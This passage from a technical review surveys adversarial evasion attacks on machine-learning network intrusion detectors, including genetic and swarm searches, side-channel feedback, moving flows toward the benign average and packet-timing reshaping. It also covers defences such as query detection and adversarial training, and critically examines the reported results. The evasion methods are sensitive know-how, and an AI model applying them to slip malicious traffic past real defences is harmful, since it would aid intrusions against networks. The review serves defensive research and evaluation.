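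The third defence looks for the similar queries that an attack sends in succession. It keeps the last 500 flows from each IP address, and a small neural network condenses each flow into three numbers, placing similar flows close together. If a new flow is on average very close to its 200 nearest neighbours in the store, the defence treats the address as an attacker and can block it. It caught four of the attacks at the 201st query, the earliest possible point, and Opt-Attack by the 208th. With adversarial training and query detection together, about 6% of flows still passed under four of the attacks and none under the fifth. Most of the remaining failures seem avoidable, since restoring one feature that the researchers had removed raised the detection rate for infiltration traffic to over 97%.

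Query detection caused no false alarms on a stream of traffic simulated from the training set. This is an easy test because the stream mixes flows from hundreds of machines, while a real sensor may send its server nearly identical flows all day. The defence also counts queries separately for each address. Pointwise needs an average of 357 queries, so an attacker with two addresses could often stay below 200 on each.

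### Genetic and swarm search

Evolutionary methods also use the detector's score, but they keep a population of altered flows and improve it over many rounds. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Alhajjar, Maxwell and Bastian, 2020) tested two such methods on NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15.

Their genetic algorithm starts with a malicious flow and 99 random variants. It holds constant the features that an attacker must not change, such as the protocol. In each round, it picks pairs of variants, cuts both at the same random point and swaps the parts after the cut. It then changes a random feature in some variants and scores every variant by the probability that a classifier assigns to "benign". Variants with higher scores are more likely to survive into the next round, and the best one always does. The search runs for up to 1,000 rounds but ends early if it stops making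 progress.

The other method is particle swarm optimisation, which Han and colleagues used to search for packets. Here it searches for feature values directly. Each of 200 candidates has a position $x$ and a velocity $v$, which the algorithm updates as follows:

$$v \leftarrow 0.7v + 0.5r_1(p-x) + 0.4r_2(g-x), \qquad x \leftarrow x+v$$

Here $p$ is the best position the candidate has found, $g$ is the best any candidate has found, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are random numbers between 0 and 1.

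Alhajjar and colleagues compared the swarm and the genetic algorithm with a random baseline, which made 250 attempts per flow. Each attempt raised up to 15 features by random amounts, and the baseline kept the attempt with the best score. The baseline therefore also used feedback, but only 250 scores per flow, compared with up to 20,000 for the swarm and 100,000 for the genetic algorithm. The researchers also trained a GAN. The table gives the share of malicious flows that each detector labelled benign, including those it had missed before the attack.

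| Detector and dataset | Unaltered | Genetic | Swarm | GAN | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, NSL-KDD | 27.0% | 77.9% | 44.4% | 86.2% | 38.9% |
| Multilayer perceptron, UNSW-NB15 | 0.6% | 39.4% | 11.7% | 53.9% | 55.1% |
| Support vector machine, UNSW-NB15 | 0.4% | 98.9% | 96.9% | 22.0% | 77.7% |
| Average of 11 detectors, UNSW-NB15 | 5.0% | 73.7% | 63.2% | 49.9% | 63.2% |

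On UNSW-NB15, random changes evaded the perceptron more often than either guided search, probably mainly because the searches never queried the perceptron. Their scores came from a vote among four other classifiers, none of them neural, so the perceptron's results measure transfer. The guided searches easily beat the random baseline against the support vector machine, which was one of the four. A search that follows one set of classifiers closely may exploit quirks that the perceptron doesn't share. On NSL-KDD, the swarm's changes made flows easier for one detector, an ensemble of trees, to catch. The ensemble missed 32.0% of the unaltered flows but only 1.0% of the altered ones.

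Random changes may also have succeeded because UNSW-NB15 makes evasion easy. Alhajjar and colleagues allowed the attacks to change the time-to-live value, one of the two features that Flood and colleagues found almost sufficient to separate benign from malicious flows in this dataset. They also set no limit on the total change, arguing that nobody looks at network traffic as they would at an image, so a random attempt could raise a feature to the top of its scaled range.

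### Two recent attacks that never see a verdict

Two recent studies present black-box attacks that don't query the target for labels, but neither tests a neural detector. In *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS*, Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025) attack a random forest without training a substitute model. Their feedback comes from side-channel readings, which are indirect signs of the detector's activity: response time, processor load, memory use, dropped packets and processing delay.

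The attacker sends traffic with slight random changes and records these readings. A statistical method finds abrupt shifts in the readings, and a regression identifies the features whose changes best explain them. These features were duration, bytes per second, packets per second and the total number of packets. The attacker then alters those features more strongly. The forest's accuracy fell from 99.25% to 48%, and its recall from 97% to 44%.

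These figures are hard to interpret. If recall means the detection rate, the results before the attack fit a test set in which about one flow in eight is malicious, but the results after it fit one in which half are. The later results also imply that the forest flagged almost half of the benign flows, so much of the drop in accuracy came from false alarms rather than evasion.

Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini describe the method as "minimal interaction", but their series of readings are 5,000 points long, about 14 times the average number of queries that Pointwise needed. They also don't explain how an outsider would read the processor load and memory use of a machine inside the victim's network, and an attacker with that kind of access might find it easier to read the detector's alerts directly.

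In *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation*, Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues (2026) do train a substitute model. Their attacker is an outsider who builds a similar network of internet-connected devices, records its traffic and trains the substitute on it. In the experiments, the attacker and the defender each received half of the same dataset. The detectors used nearest neighbours, a decision tree, a random forest and XGBoost.

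The attack moves a malicious flow towards the average benign flow by changing its duration and the number of packets and bytes it sends. In each round, it tries the seven combinations of these features, stopping as soon as the substitute classifies the flow as benign. If none works, it takes a larger step, for up to ten rounds. It therefore needs at most 70 labels per flow, all from the attacker's own model. Like HopSkipJump run on a substitute, the procedure is model-agnostic but depends on transfer. Debicha and colleagues report that the altered traffic evaded the detectors.

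### Whether a detector answers its attacker

The results for Tiki-Taka assume that the attacker learns the detector's label after every query, although outsiders can't normally see its alerts. Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras argue that the network's behaviour reveals the label. If a flow passes, the victim's machine acknowledges it, and if the system blocks it, the attacker gets no response. Their example is a web flood, in which each request that gets through receives a response with a status code.

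This reply works for an intrusion prevention system, which blocks traffic as soon as it classifies it as malicious, but not for a passive detector, which examines a copy of the traffic and raises an alert while the original packets continue to their destination. The victim's machine answers flagged and unflagged flows alike, so an acknowledgement doesn't reveal the label.

Even a blocking system gives poor feedback if it relies on flow statistics. An exporter such as CICFlowMeter writes a flow's row only when the connection ends or times out, and the server may have answered many packets by then. The attacker would have to infer the label from whether later connections fail, and if the system blocks by address, each detection found this way would use up one of the attacker's addresses. A missing reply is also ambiguous, because the system may have blocked the flow, a firewall may have dropped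 it, or the server may be busy, which is the effect a flood is meant to have.

HopSkipJump averages over many random changes, so it can tolerate a few wrong labels, but a single wrong label in a binary search along a line makes the attacker continue in the wrong half. An attacker who sees only whether connections are blocked also gets no score, and so cannot use ZOO or the evolutionary searches as described here.

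The number of queries is a separate obstacle. At one query a minute, Pointwise would take about six hours per flow and HopSkipJump more than five weeks. Many of these queries would raise alerts, because a boundary search must repeatedly cross into the region that the detector flags. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini call query methods such as ZOO and Opt-Attack "completely impractical" because of the resources they use and the logs they leave. They don't measure how often operators would notice, but in Tiki-Taka's experiments, a query detector could detect attacks automatically after about 200 queries.

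The acknowledgement argument therefore supports only an attacker who needs no more than a few hundred labels and faces a system that blocks quickly and consistently, which is narrower than the threat assumed in the experiments. An attacker who buys or copies the same detector could avoid both problems by querying it in private, where nobody counts the queries and every label is visible. The adversarial examples would then have to work on the victim's installation, which may have been trained on different traffic.

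## Experiments with no access to the detector

An attacker who never learns how a detector classifies any traffic can still guess which changes will help malicious flows pass. In *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021) regard this as the most realistic case. Their attacker can guess some of the detector's features from general expertise, but gets no feedback and can't reach the training data. These attacks are model-agnostic in the strictest sense because they use neither a model of the detector nor its outputs. Most still need examples of harmless traffic, and experimenters often supply better examples than an outsider could collect.

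### Adding to a few flow statistics

Apruzzese and Colajanni showed in *Evading botnet detectors* (2018) that slight changes to a botnet's traffic could get it past a random forest. Apruzzese, Ferretti and colleagues also tested a neural network in *Addressing Adversarial Attacks Against Security Systems Based on Machine Learning* (2019). Their attacker has infected machines inside a company and wants to hide the machines' communications with a command server. The attacker knows that the company's detector was trained on similar malware, but cannot observe the detector.

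The researchers simulated this by slightly increasing the bytes exchanged, the duration and the number of packets in the malicious flows of CTU-13, without computing the increases from any model. In a separate poisoning test in the same paper, they added up to 1,024 bytes, 1 to 5 seconds and 1 to 10 packets, which gives an idea of the scale.

Alatwi and Morisset report that recall on unaltered traffic ranged from 93% for nearest neighbours to 97% for the random forest, with the multilayer perceptron in between. After the additions, recall fell to 31% for the perceptron and 34% for the forest, with nearest neighbours in between. About two thirds of the botnet flows that the detectors had caught before now went undetected. The perceptron, the only neural network of the three, did slightly worse than the others, but the difference is too small to suggest a weakness peculiar to neural networks.

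In *AppCon*, Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2020) repeated the idea with fixed additions. They raised every combination of four statistics (duration, packets, bytes sent and bytes received) by nine amounts, and recalculated dependent statistics such as packets per second. A botnet's operator controls both the infected machine and the command server, so altering the bytes received is more plausible here than in most intrusions. The five detectors included two neural ones, a multilayer perceptron and Wide and Deep, which combines a linear model with a deep network. Wide and Deep's average detection rate fell from 92% to 46%, while a random forest caught about 31% of the altered flows.

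These averages cover 135 variants of the attack for each botnet family, and they give an increase of a single unit the same weight as the largest step. The best variant must therefore have done better than the average, but an attacker without feedback would not know which one it was.

Neither paper explains why such small additions work so well. One likely reason is that each botnet family had its own copy of each detector, and malware that repeats the same exchange produces almost identical rows. A classifier can then recognise the family by a narrow range of values, much like a signature, and a few extra bytes move the flow outside that range.

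### Imitating benign flows

Adding bytes makes a flow less similar to known attacks, but not necessarily similar to harmless traffic. Chen and colleagues designed AIDAE (Anti-Intrusion Detection AutoEncoder) to imitate normal traffic. As Alatwi and Morisset describe it, AIDAE combines an autoencoder with a GAN to learn the distribution of normal traffic features, then generates new random rows that follow it. It also learns how discrete features, such as protocol, relate to continuous ones, such as duration. Training requires no feedback from the detector.

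Chen and colleagues tested AIDAE on NSL-KDD, UNSW-NB15 and CIC-IDS2017 against seven classifiers, including a convolutional network and an LSTM. Alatwi and Morisset report final detection rates between 0.94 and 7.11, apparently in per cent.

Such low rates are what one would expect from any good copy of benign traffic. Suppose the altered malicious rows follow exactly the same distribution as benign rows. Then, for any detector that judges one row at a time,

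$$P(\text{alert}\mid\text{altered attack}) = P(\text{alert}\mid\text{benign})$$

The detection rate therefore equals the false alarm rate, whatever the architecture. A detector with a 1% false alarm rate would catch 1% of these attacks. An attacker could get the same result without a GAN by copying rows from a recording of harmless traffic.

The difficult part is making an intrusion produce such a row. As Alatwi and Morisset describe it, AIDAE generates new rows rather than adjusting particular malicious ones. If nothing in a row comes from an intrusion, a detector that labels it benign is correct. The attacker would still have to find packets that carry out the intrusion and match the generated statistics, the problem Han and colleagues tackled with their swarm search.

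### Moving flows towards the benign average

A simpler form of imitation keeps part of the malicious flow and moves the rest towards the average harmless flow. In *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, Atif and Ali (2026) used it to compare XGBoost with the language model RoBERTa. RoBERTa takes text as input, so they wrote out each flow as a list of feature names and values. They then fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, here about 0.82% of the total.

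The data came from a version of UNSW-NB15 with features in the standard NetFlow format. Atif and Ali first removed nine features that might identify the machines in the laboratory rather than their behaviour. When they removed only the two time-to-live features, XGBoost missed 97% of the attacks in a second dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018. When they removed all nine, it missed 13%. Its performance on UNSW-NB15 hardly changed, so a test on that dataset alone would not have revealed the problem.

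The attack uses one formula. If $x$ is a malicious flow, $\mu$ is the average of the benign training flows and $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the attack, the altered flow is

$$x' = (1-\varepsilon)x + \varepsilon\mu$$

At a strength of 0.4, the flow moves 40% of the way to the average, as in the earlier example with the invented detector. Atif and Ali then correct obvious impossibilities, such as fractional packet counts, and leave the protocol and five other features unchanged. The attacker never uses the detector, but the average comes from the detector's own training data. An outsider would have to estimate that average from other traffic.

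They tested 15,000 altered malicious flows and 15,000 unaltered benign ones and reported F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged flows that are malicious). Because the two groups are the same size, the detection rate equals $F_1(1+f)/(2-F_1)$, where $f$ is the false alarm rate. The table gives detection rates calculated this way.

| Strength ($\varepsilon$) | XGBoost | RoBERTa |
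|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| 0.05 | 95.1% | 95.0% |
| 0.10 | 94.7% | 96.8% |
| 0.15 | 53.2% | 92.2% |
| 0.20 | 45.1% | 94.5% |
| 0.30 | 59.2% | 92.2% |
| 0.40 | 69.9% | 80.6% |
| 0.50 | 63.2% | 90.3% |
| 0.70 | 49.0% | 86.7% |
| 1.00 | 0% | 100% |

XGBoost's detection rate falls by more than 40 percentage points between attack strengths of 0.10 and 0.15, then partly recovers at higher strengths. Atif and Ali suggest that the flows cross thresholds in different trees at different points, so a stronger attack can undo some of the effect of a weaker one. An attacker without feedback from the detector would not know which strength to choose.

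#### One decision counted 15,000 times

The last row of the table provides almost no information, despite its extreme detection rates. At full strength, the formula reduces to $x'=\mu$, so every malicious flow has the same values in the 23 features that the attack can change. Atif and Ali counted 8,350 distinct altered rows at every strength up to 0.5, 8,349 at 0.7 and only one at 1. XGBoost labels this one row benign and RoBERTa labels it an attack, which gives detection rates of 0% and 100%. Each rate comes from one decision repeated 15,000 times, so the effective sample size is one. Atif and Ali therefore leave the result out of their chart and base no claims on it.

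Flows can lose variety while remaining distinct, and the number of distinct rows doesn't measure that loss. Before any corrections, the distance between two altered flows is $(1-\varepsilon)$ times the distance between the originals. At a strength of 0.7, the flows are spread over a range 30% as wide as before, and a detector may treat many distinct flows alike. The 15,000 unaltered flows also contain only 8,350 distinct rows, so the sample is smaller than it looks even before the attack.

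Atif and Ali propose keeping more variety by moving each flow towards a nearby benign flow or the centre of a cluster of benign flows. FlowMerge, an earlier method by Abusnaina and colleagues, similarly combines a malicious flow with one from the class the attacker wants to imitate, by averaging or adding their features. Alatwi and Morisset report that it fooled a convolutional network every time, and that training the network on standard adversarial examples did not protect it. They note that the experiment gave the attacker complete knowledge of the classifier, although merging needs only the features of the two flows.

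#### Whether the language model is more robust

Atif and Ali conclude that RoBERTa is much more robust to this attack. They point out that it flags only 0.8% of benign flows, so its high detection rate can't come from calling everything an attack. The 0.8% figure is the same at every attack strength because they never alter the benign flows.

But RoBERTa could be flagging any unfamiliar row, whether or not it comes from an intrusion. At full strength, it flags even the average benign row, which contains almost nothing from an attack, perhaps because an average of many different flows resembles none of them. The model trained on UNSW-NB15 also flagged 38,780 of 50,000 benign flows when Atif and Ali tested it on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. To tell whether RoBERTa is robust or just flags unfamiliar rows, they could have moved benign flows towards the same average and counted the false alarms.

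The comparison is also limited because Atif and Ali trained XGBoost four times but RoBERTa only once, and used about 13% of the test data to choose which version of RoBERTa to test. They call their results an upper bound on robustness because some altered flows may be impossible to produce with real packets, but that limitation would make the real attacker weaker than the simulated one, and the detectors more robust than measured. The results could still overstate robustness, since an attacker who aimed at nearby benign flows might do better.

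### Reshaping packet timing

Changing the time between packets avoids the problem of turning a row of features back into traffic. In *TANTRA*, Sharon, Berend and colleagues (2021) trained an LSTM on benign packets to predict the gap before the next packet from the sizes and times of recent ones. The attack then sends the malicious packets, with their contents unchanged, at the gaps the LSTM predicts for packets of their size. Han and colleagues had also altered timing, but they prepared the whole sequence in advance, whereas TANTRA chooses one gap at a time, so it can adapt to the target's replies.

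Timing affects a surprising number of features. Kitsune's feature extractor, AfterImage, keeps running statistics in which older packets count for less. Each new packet updates the weight $w$, a kind of fading packet count, as follows:

$$w \leftarrow 2^{-\lambda\Delta t}w+1$$

Here $\Delta t$ is the time since the previous packet and $\lambda$ sets how fast the count fades. With packets at regular intervals, $w$ settles at $1/(1-2^{-\lambda\Delta t})$. If $\lambda$ is 1, $w$ reaches about 1,443 when a flood sends a packet every millisecond, but only about 15 when packets arrive every tenth of a second.

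Sharon and colleagues report an average evasion success of 99.99% across eight types of intrusion and three detectors: a single autoencoder, Kitsune's group of autoencoders, and an isolation forest, which flags points that random splits easily separate from the rest. All three train only on benign traffic and read AfterImage features, so the result is limited evidence that the attack works on other kinds of detector, particularly since Han and colleagues' attack also worked best on autoencoders that used packet statistics.

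The attacker also needs recorded benign traffic from the specific connection that will carry the attack, because TANTRA trains its LSTM on that traffic. Recording it usually requires a foothold in the network, which is more than the ongoing connection to the target network that Sharon and colleagues describe as the only requirement.

A master's thesis at Purdue University, *Evaluating Traffic Reshaping Attacks Against Machine-Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bushur, 2026), raises doubts about whether the LSTM is necessary. It compared an LSTM attack modelled on TANTRA with one that puts the same fixed gap between all packets. The intrusions included a flood, botnet traffic, fuzzing and a wiretap. The fixed gap often worked about as well as the LSTM, and both substantially reduced Kitsune's ability to detect malicious traffic.

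Perfectly even packet spacing does not closely resemble most benign traffic. If it works as well as learned timing, TANTRA's success may come mainly from breaking up bursts of packets rather than from resembling benign traffic. The attack would then be easier to carry out, because a fixed gap requires no neural network.

Reshaping the traffic this way would also make evading the detector less useful for some intrusions. A flood of one million packets takes about 17 minutes at one packet per millisecond and 28 hours at ten packets per second. The slower flood probably wouldn't overwhelm anything. A wiretap tolerates delays much better, so the same reshaping could leave it largely intact.

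### What has failed when an attack succeeds

A modified malicious flow may evade detection because the model is poor, because the features can't separate it from harmless traffic, or because the modification has removed what made it an attack. Experiments with defences give some indication of which explanation applies.

On CTU-13, much of the problem seems to be that the detectors relied heavily on statistics that a botnet's operator can easily change. In their 2019 paper, Apruzzese and colleagues retrained the detectors without the three statistics that the attack changes. The attack's additions then had no effect, but the detectors performed unacceptably on ordinary traffic. Alatwi and Morisset give a recall of 76% for the perceptron and 89% for the random forest.

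Apruzzese and colleagues also tried keeping the features and adding altered flows to the training data. Recall under attack rose to between 49% for nearest neighbours and 60% for the random forest, still far below the original level. Retraining should have helped more if the only fault had been a badly placed boundary between the classes, so many of the altered flows probably resemble benign ones in the features that the detectors use.

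*AppCon* instead defends the detector by restricting the values a flow may have. Apruzzese and colleagues measured the traffic of five common applications, including Skype and Microsoft Teams, and accepted only flows that fit at least one of them. This blocked more than 75% of the altered botnet flows, and a random forest trained on the accepted traffic caught about 44% of the rest. The filter works as intended only if it covers every application the organisation uses. Otherwise, it also blocks harmless traffic or passes it to another defence.

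The timing attacks suggest that the weakness lies more in Kitsune's model than in its features. Bushur trained a random forest, a boosted-tree model (LightGBM) and a neural network (TabNet) on the same AfterImage features that Kitsune uses. Models trained on both original and reshaped malicious traffic were the most robust, and the classifiers could often distinguish benign traffic, original malicious traffic and reshaped malicious traffic. The features must therefore still contain evidence of the intrusion, or at least of the reshaping, that Kitsune fails to use because it learns only from benign traffic. However, training on both kinds of malicious traffic requires examples of the reshaping, and some models trained on only one kind failed on the other.

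The model also matters in the test with the benign average. At a strength of 0.2, XGBoost caught 45% of the flows and RoBERTa caught 94%, so the altered flows still differed detectably from benign ones. It is unclear whether RoBERTa detected the intrusion or the alteration.

The more an attacker changes an intrusion, the harder it is to distinguish evasion from an ordinary failure to recognise something new. Apruzzese and colleagues (2021) point out that an attacker could write malware unlike anything in the training data, but argue that this would defeat the purpose of an adversarial attack, which is to hide an existing intrusion with a small change. Writing new malware might be more effective than making a small change. When Atif and Ali trained XGBoost on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and tested it on UNSW-NB15, it caught only 3.9% of the attacks, although nobody had altered them.

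## Experiments that run both categories against the same detectors

Separate experiments can't show whether model-based or model-agnostic attacks work better, because they use different detectors, data and permitted changes. A few studies run both kinds of attack against the same detectors. All of them treat the two kinds unequally in some respect, but they show some conditions under which each did more damage. Several also test defences, which gives some evidence on whether a defence against one kind also works against the other.

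### What a fair comparison requires

A fair comparison runs model-based and model-agnostic attacks against the same trained detector, using the same malicious flows, because some flows lie much closer to the detection threshold than others. Both attacks should also have the same perturbation budget, measured in the same norm on identically scaled features, and be able to change the same features. An attack should count as successful when the detector classifies a malicious flow as benign after flagging the unmodified version. A query-based attack can fail after 80 queries and succeed after 50,000, so researchers also have to report the query limit.

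Even a comparison that meets all these conditions can mislead if the detector fails under any change of a given size, including a random one. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), Nassiri, Challa and colleagues check for this by adding random noise with the same budget as the attack, and define the gap as the attack's evasion rate minus the rate for noise. If PGD changed 60% of predictions and noise changed 55%, the gap would be only 5 points, and computing a gradient would have helped the attacker very little.

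Comparing FGSM with uniform noise can exaggerate the value of the gradient, because the noise typically makes smaller changes. Nassiri and colleagues draw each change uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, so its typical (root mean square) size is $\epsilon/\sqrt{3}$, or about $0.58\epsilon$, while FGSM changes every feature by the full $\epsilon$. For the invented detector with a budget of 0.2, the true gradient always hides the malicious flow, random signs hide it 25% of the time, and uniform noise hides it only about 3% of the time. Random changes of exactly $\pm\epsilon$ would be a stricter control.

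The study attacked XGBoost and two tabular foundation models, neural networks that classify new rows using labelled examples supplied with them. The researchers trained a substitute model to copy each target's probabilities, then ran PGD on the substitute. On CIC-IDS2017, they first removed seven features that could each separate benign from malicious flows with more than 97% accuracy. PGD outperformed the noise in most settings, so the gradient's direction usually helped even after transfer. However, the evasion rate counts any changed prediction, including benign flows that became false alarms.

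### Eight attacks computed on one network

The widest comparison is *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, by Huda Ali Alatawi. It tests 15 detectors on NF-UQ-NIDS, which combines several older datasets in one format. The model-based attacks are FGSM, PGD, JSMA, two versions of C&W, and DeepFool, which repeatedly estimates the shortest step across a model's decision boundary. The model-agnostic attacks are HopSkipJump and ZOO. Alatawi used one feed-forward network with two hidden layers to compute every altered flow, then tested the same flows on the other 14 detectors.

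The feed-forward network's recall fell from 92% to 57%. This understates the damage, because the second figure pools 205,224 altered malicious flows with 230,879 unaltered ones. The detection rate $r$ on the altered flows alone is about

$$r \approx \frac{436{,}103\times0.57 - 230{,}879\times0.92}{205{,}224} \approx 0.18$$

The same calculation gives 68% for a separate multilayer perceptron and 29% for a random forest. It gives about 44% for the average of all 15 detectors, so 56% of the altered flows passed. Alatawi reports an average success rate of 56% in the results but 41% in the abstract, so the abstract's figure is probably a mistake.

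Model-based attacks had both the highest and the lowest success rates. PGD, FGSM and DeepFool had median success rates of 82% to 88% across the detectors. HopSkipJump averaged 53%, the L2 version of C&W averaged 47%, and ZOO was lower. JSMA and the L-infinity version of C&W had the lowest medians.

The size of the changes may explain part of this ranking. C&W and HopSkipJump, unlike FGSM, stop just beyond the boundary of the model they run on, so another detector with a slightly different boundary may still flag the flow. But DeepFool also looks for a small change, and its changes transferred well. Alatawi does not report how far each attack moved the flows, so the explanation remains untested.

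The design also removes the main advantage of HopSkipJump and ZOO, their ability to adapt to the target's outputs. Both attacks queried only the feed-forward network, so their results on the other detectors measure transfer. They could have done much better by querying each detector directly.

### Substitute and query attacks on CIC-IDS2017

Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi's *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of AI Intrusion Detection Systems Using Automated Traffic Generation* compares substitute-based FGSM and PGD with the two query attacks. The detectors are a multilayer perceptron, a convolutional network, a random forest and logistic regression, and the substitute is a second perceptron trained on similar data. The paper reports results for all four attacks at an L-infinity budget of 0.03, with features scaled to between 0 and 1, but the gradient attacks used 20,000 flows and the query attacks used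 1,000.

The table combines the neural-network results from both studies. The detection rates after attack are the ones calculated above.

| Source | Network | Attack | Category | Access | Budget | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alatawi | Feed-forward | All eight | Six model-based, two model-agnostic | White-box | Not given | Detection rate | 92% | 18% |
| Alatawi | Perceptron | Same altered flows | Both | Transfer | Not given | Detection rate | 91% | 68% |
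| Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi | Perceptron | FGSM | Model-based | Substitute | 0.03 | Accuracy | 98.2% | 71.0% |
| Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi | Perceptron | PGD | Model-based | Substitute | 0.03 | Accuracy | 98.2% | 35.0% |
| Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi | Perceptron | HopSkipJump | Model-agnostic | Labels | 0.03 | Accuracy | 97.9% | 92.1% |
| Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi | Convolutional | FGSM | Model-based | Substitute | 0.03 | Accuracy | 94.1% | 72.5% |
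| Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi | Convolutional | PGD | Model-based | Substitute | 0.03 | Accuracy | 94.1% | 80.5% |
| Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi | Convolutional | HopSkipJump | Model-agnostic | Labels | 0.03 | Accuracy | 93.8% | 83.3% |

PGD lowers the perceptron's accuracy far more than HopSkipJump does, but much of the difference comes from false alarms. Accuracy is measured over all flows, and about 81% of CIC-IDS2017 is benign by Mohammadian and colleagues' counts. At 35% accuracy under PGD, the perceptron must have mislabeled more than half of the benign flows, even if it also missed every attack.

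Ranking attacks on the convolutional network by accuracy may even put them in the wrong order. Under PGD, the network's accuracy stayed close to 80% at all three budgets from 0.01 to 0.05, which is roughly what it would score by labelling every flow benign. FGSM reduced accuracy further, perhaps because it also caused false alarms. PGD could therefore have hidden more intrusions than FGSM despite leaving accuracy higher.

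The query attacks, HopSkipJump and ZOO, ran for only ten rounds each. ZOO looked at four features per round, so it made at most 40 slope estimates for 78 features. It reduced the random forest's accuracy from 99.7% to 94.9% and had no effect on logistic regression. Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi did not run ZOO on the neural networks, although those also produce the scores it needs.

It is also unclear which model the query attacks queried. According to the description of the experimental design, they generated flows on the substitute, but the explanation of ZOO refers to the detectors' own scores. If the attacks queried the substitute, the HopSkipJump results measure transfer, as they do in Alatawi's study.

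### Neural networks and random forests

Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi conclude that the random forest is the most robust of their four detectors. Its accuracy was 80.49% under both FGSM and PGD at every budget. However, a forest that labelled every flow benign, as Raj and colleagues' forest did, would score almost the same, so the stable accuracy may mean that the forest missed nearly every intrusion, even at the smallest budget.

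A second test, on one day of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, has the same problem. The forest scored 72.0% both before and after the attacks, and 72.6% of the flows were benign. It had probably missed nearly all the intrusions before the attacks altered them, so the attacks could have hidden very few more.

The other studies also suggest that tree-based detectors can be very fragile. Alatawi's forest caught about 29% of the altered flows, compared with 68% for the perceptron. *Toward Adversarial Robustness Network Intrusion Detection Based on Multi-Model Ensemble Approach* (Le, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared boosted trees with neural networks on RT_IOT2022, a dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices. XGBoost's accuracy fell from about 99.5% to 28% under both FGSM and PGD, which were applied through a substitute model or XGBoost's output scores. A perceptron with shortcut connections between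 its layers averaged 94.4% over six attacks, so its accuracy must have stayed above 66% under each of them.

Trees and networks respond differently to small changes, and feature scaling may widen the difference. Suppose a flow sent 1,000 bytes and the largest flow in the training data sent a billion. Scaled to between 0 and 1, the flow's value is 0.000001, and a change of 0.01 adds ten million bytes. A tree that splits at 5,000 bytes will send the altered flow down the other branch. In a network that multiplies this feature by 5, the same change shifts the weighted sum by only 0.05. Larger perturbation budgets would make little difference to the tree, since the smallest one already pushes the flow past the threshold.

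If this explanation is right, random noise should harm trees almost as much as a gradient attack. Le and colleagues found this on Web_IDS23, a dataset of attacks on web applications. Gaussian noise, uniform noise, FGSM and PGD all reduced XGBoost's accuracy from 98.3% to between 27% and 32%.

However, LightGBM, another ensemble of boosted trees, caught about 75% of Alatawi's altered flows, more than any of the other 14 detectors. Comparing one neural network with one forest therefore can't show which family is safer.

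### Which category did more damage

*AMDS* reports the strongest result in favour of model-agnostic attacks, but its model-agnostic changes were about two and a half times as large as its model-based ones. Its undefended ensemble of six classifiers, one of them neural, remained 95.9% accurate under both FGSM and PGD, which could change a feature by at most 0.02 standard deviations. Accuracy fell to 54.5% when the attack added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, and to 49.1% when it added a fixed offset of 0.05 standard deviations to every feature.

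The gradient results also conflict. PGD limited to an L2 distance of 0.02 reduced accuracy to 82.6%. Every change within that limit also falls within an L-infinity budget of 0.02, so PGD with the L-infinity budget should have lowered accuracy at least as much, but accuracy stayed at 95.9%. The L-infinity version must have missed many changes that would have worked.

| Source | Size of changes | Flows | Measure | Noise as a control |
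|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alatawi | Not given | Same number for each attack | Malicious flows that pass | None |
| Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi | 0.03 in the shared tests | 20,000 or 1,000 | Accuracy over all flows | None |
| *AMDS* | Larger for model-agnostic noise and offset | Fewer for C&W | Accuracy | Noise too large to serve as a control |

The best evidence that model-based attacks do more damage comes from transfer tests. When every attack ran on the same network, PGD, FGSM and DeepFool fooled other detectors more often than HopSkipJump or ZOO. PGD also outperformed uniform noise in most of Nassiri and colleagues' tests. However, model-agnostic attacks did more damage in *AMDS*, where they made larger changes. Random noise roughly matched gradient attacks against Le and colleagues' XGBoost detector.

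These results don't show whether PGD would beat a query attack that makes tens of thousands of queries to the target. To find out, researchers would have to run both on the same neural detector with the same budget and count only the malicious flows that the detector had caught before the attack. They would also need to report the number of queries, since the ranking may be different for an attacker limited to a few hundred.

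### Adversarial training

Adversarial training can in principle protect against both categories. It replaces the ordinary training objective with a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\leq\epsilon} J(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

The inner part finds the change $\delta$ within the budget that most increases the detector's error $J$ on flow $x$ with label $y$. The outer part adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to reduce the average worst-case error. In practice, PGD usually approximates the inner maximum, and the detector then trains on the altered flows with their correct labels.

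The inner problem covers every change within the budget, regardless of which algorithm might find it. If training solved it perfectly and the protection extended to new flows, the detector would resist both model-based and model-agnostic attacks up to $\epsilon$. Protection can fail if PGD misses the worst change, new flows differ from the training data, or the attacker exceeds the budget.

In the invented detector, an attack with a budget of 0.2 can lower the malicious flow's total by up to 1.6, which is enough to hide the flow because its total is only 1.1. Real adversarial training would adjust the weights as well as the bias, but raising the bias alone from $-2.1$ to $-1.55$ increases the total to 1.65, so no attack within the budget can hide the flow. The same change raises the total of a harmless flow, $(0.4,0.4,0.6)$, from $-0.3$ to 0.25, which causes a false alarm.

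Debicha, Dricot and colleagues (2021) ran an early test on intrusion detectors in *Adversarial Training for Deep Learning-based Intrusion Detection Systems*. They trained a network with two hidden layers on NSL-KDD and attacked it with increasingly large perturbations. Its accuracy fell from 99.6% to 14.1% under FGSM and 8.9% under BIM and PGD. Malicious flows made up 11,725 of the 25,193 test records, so the detection rate under PGD was at most 19%.

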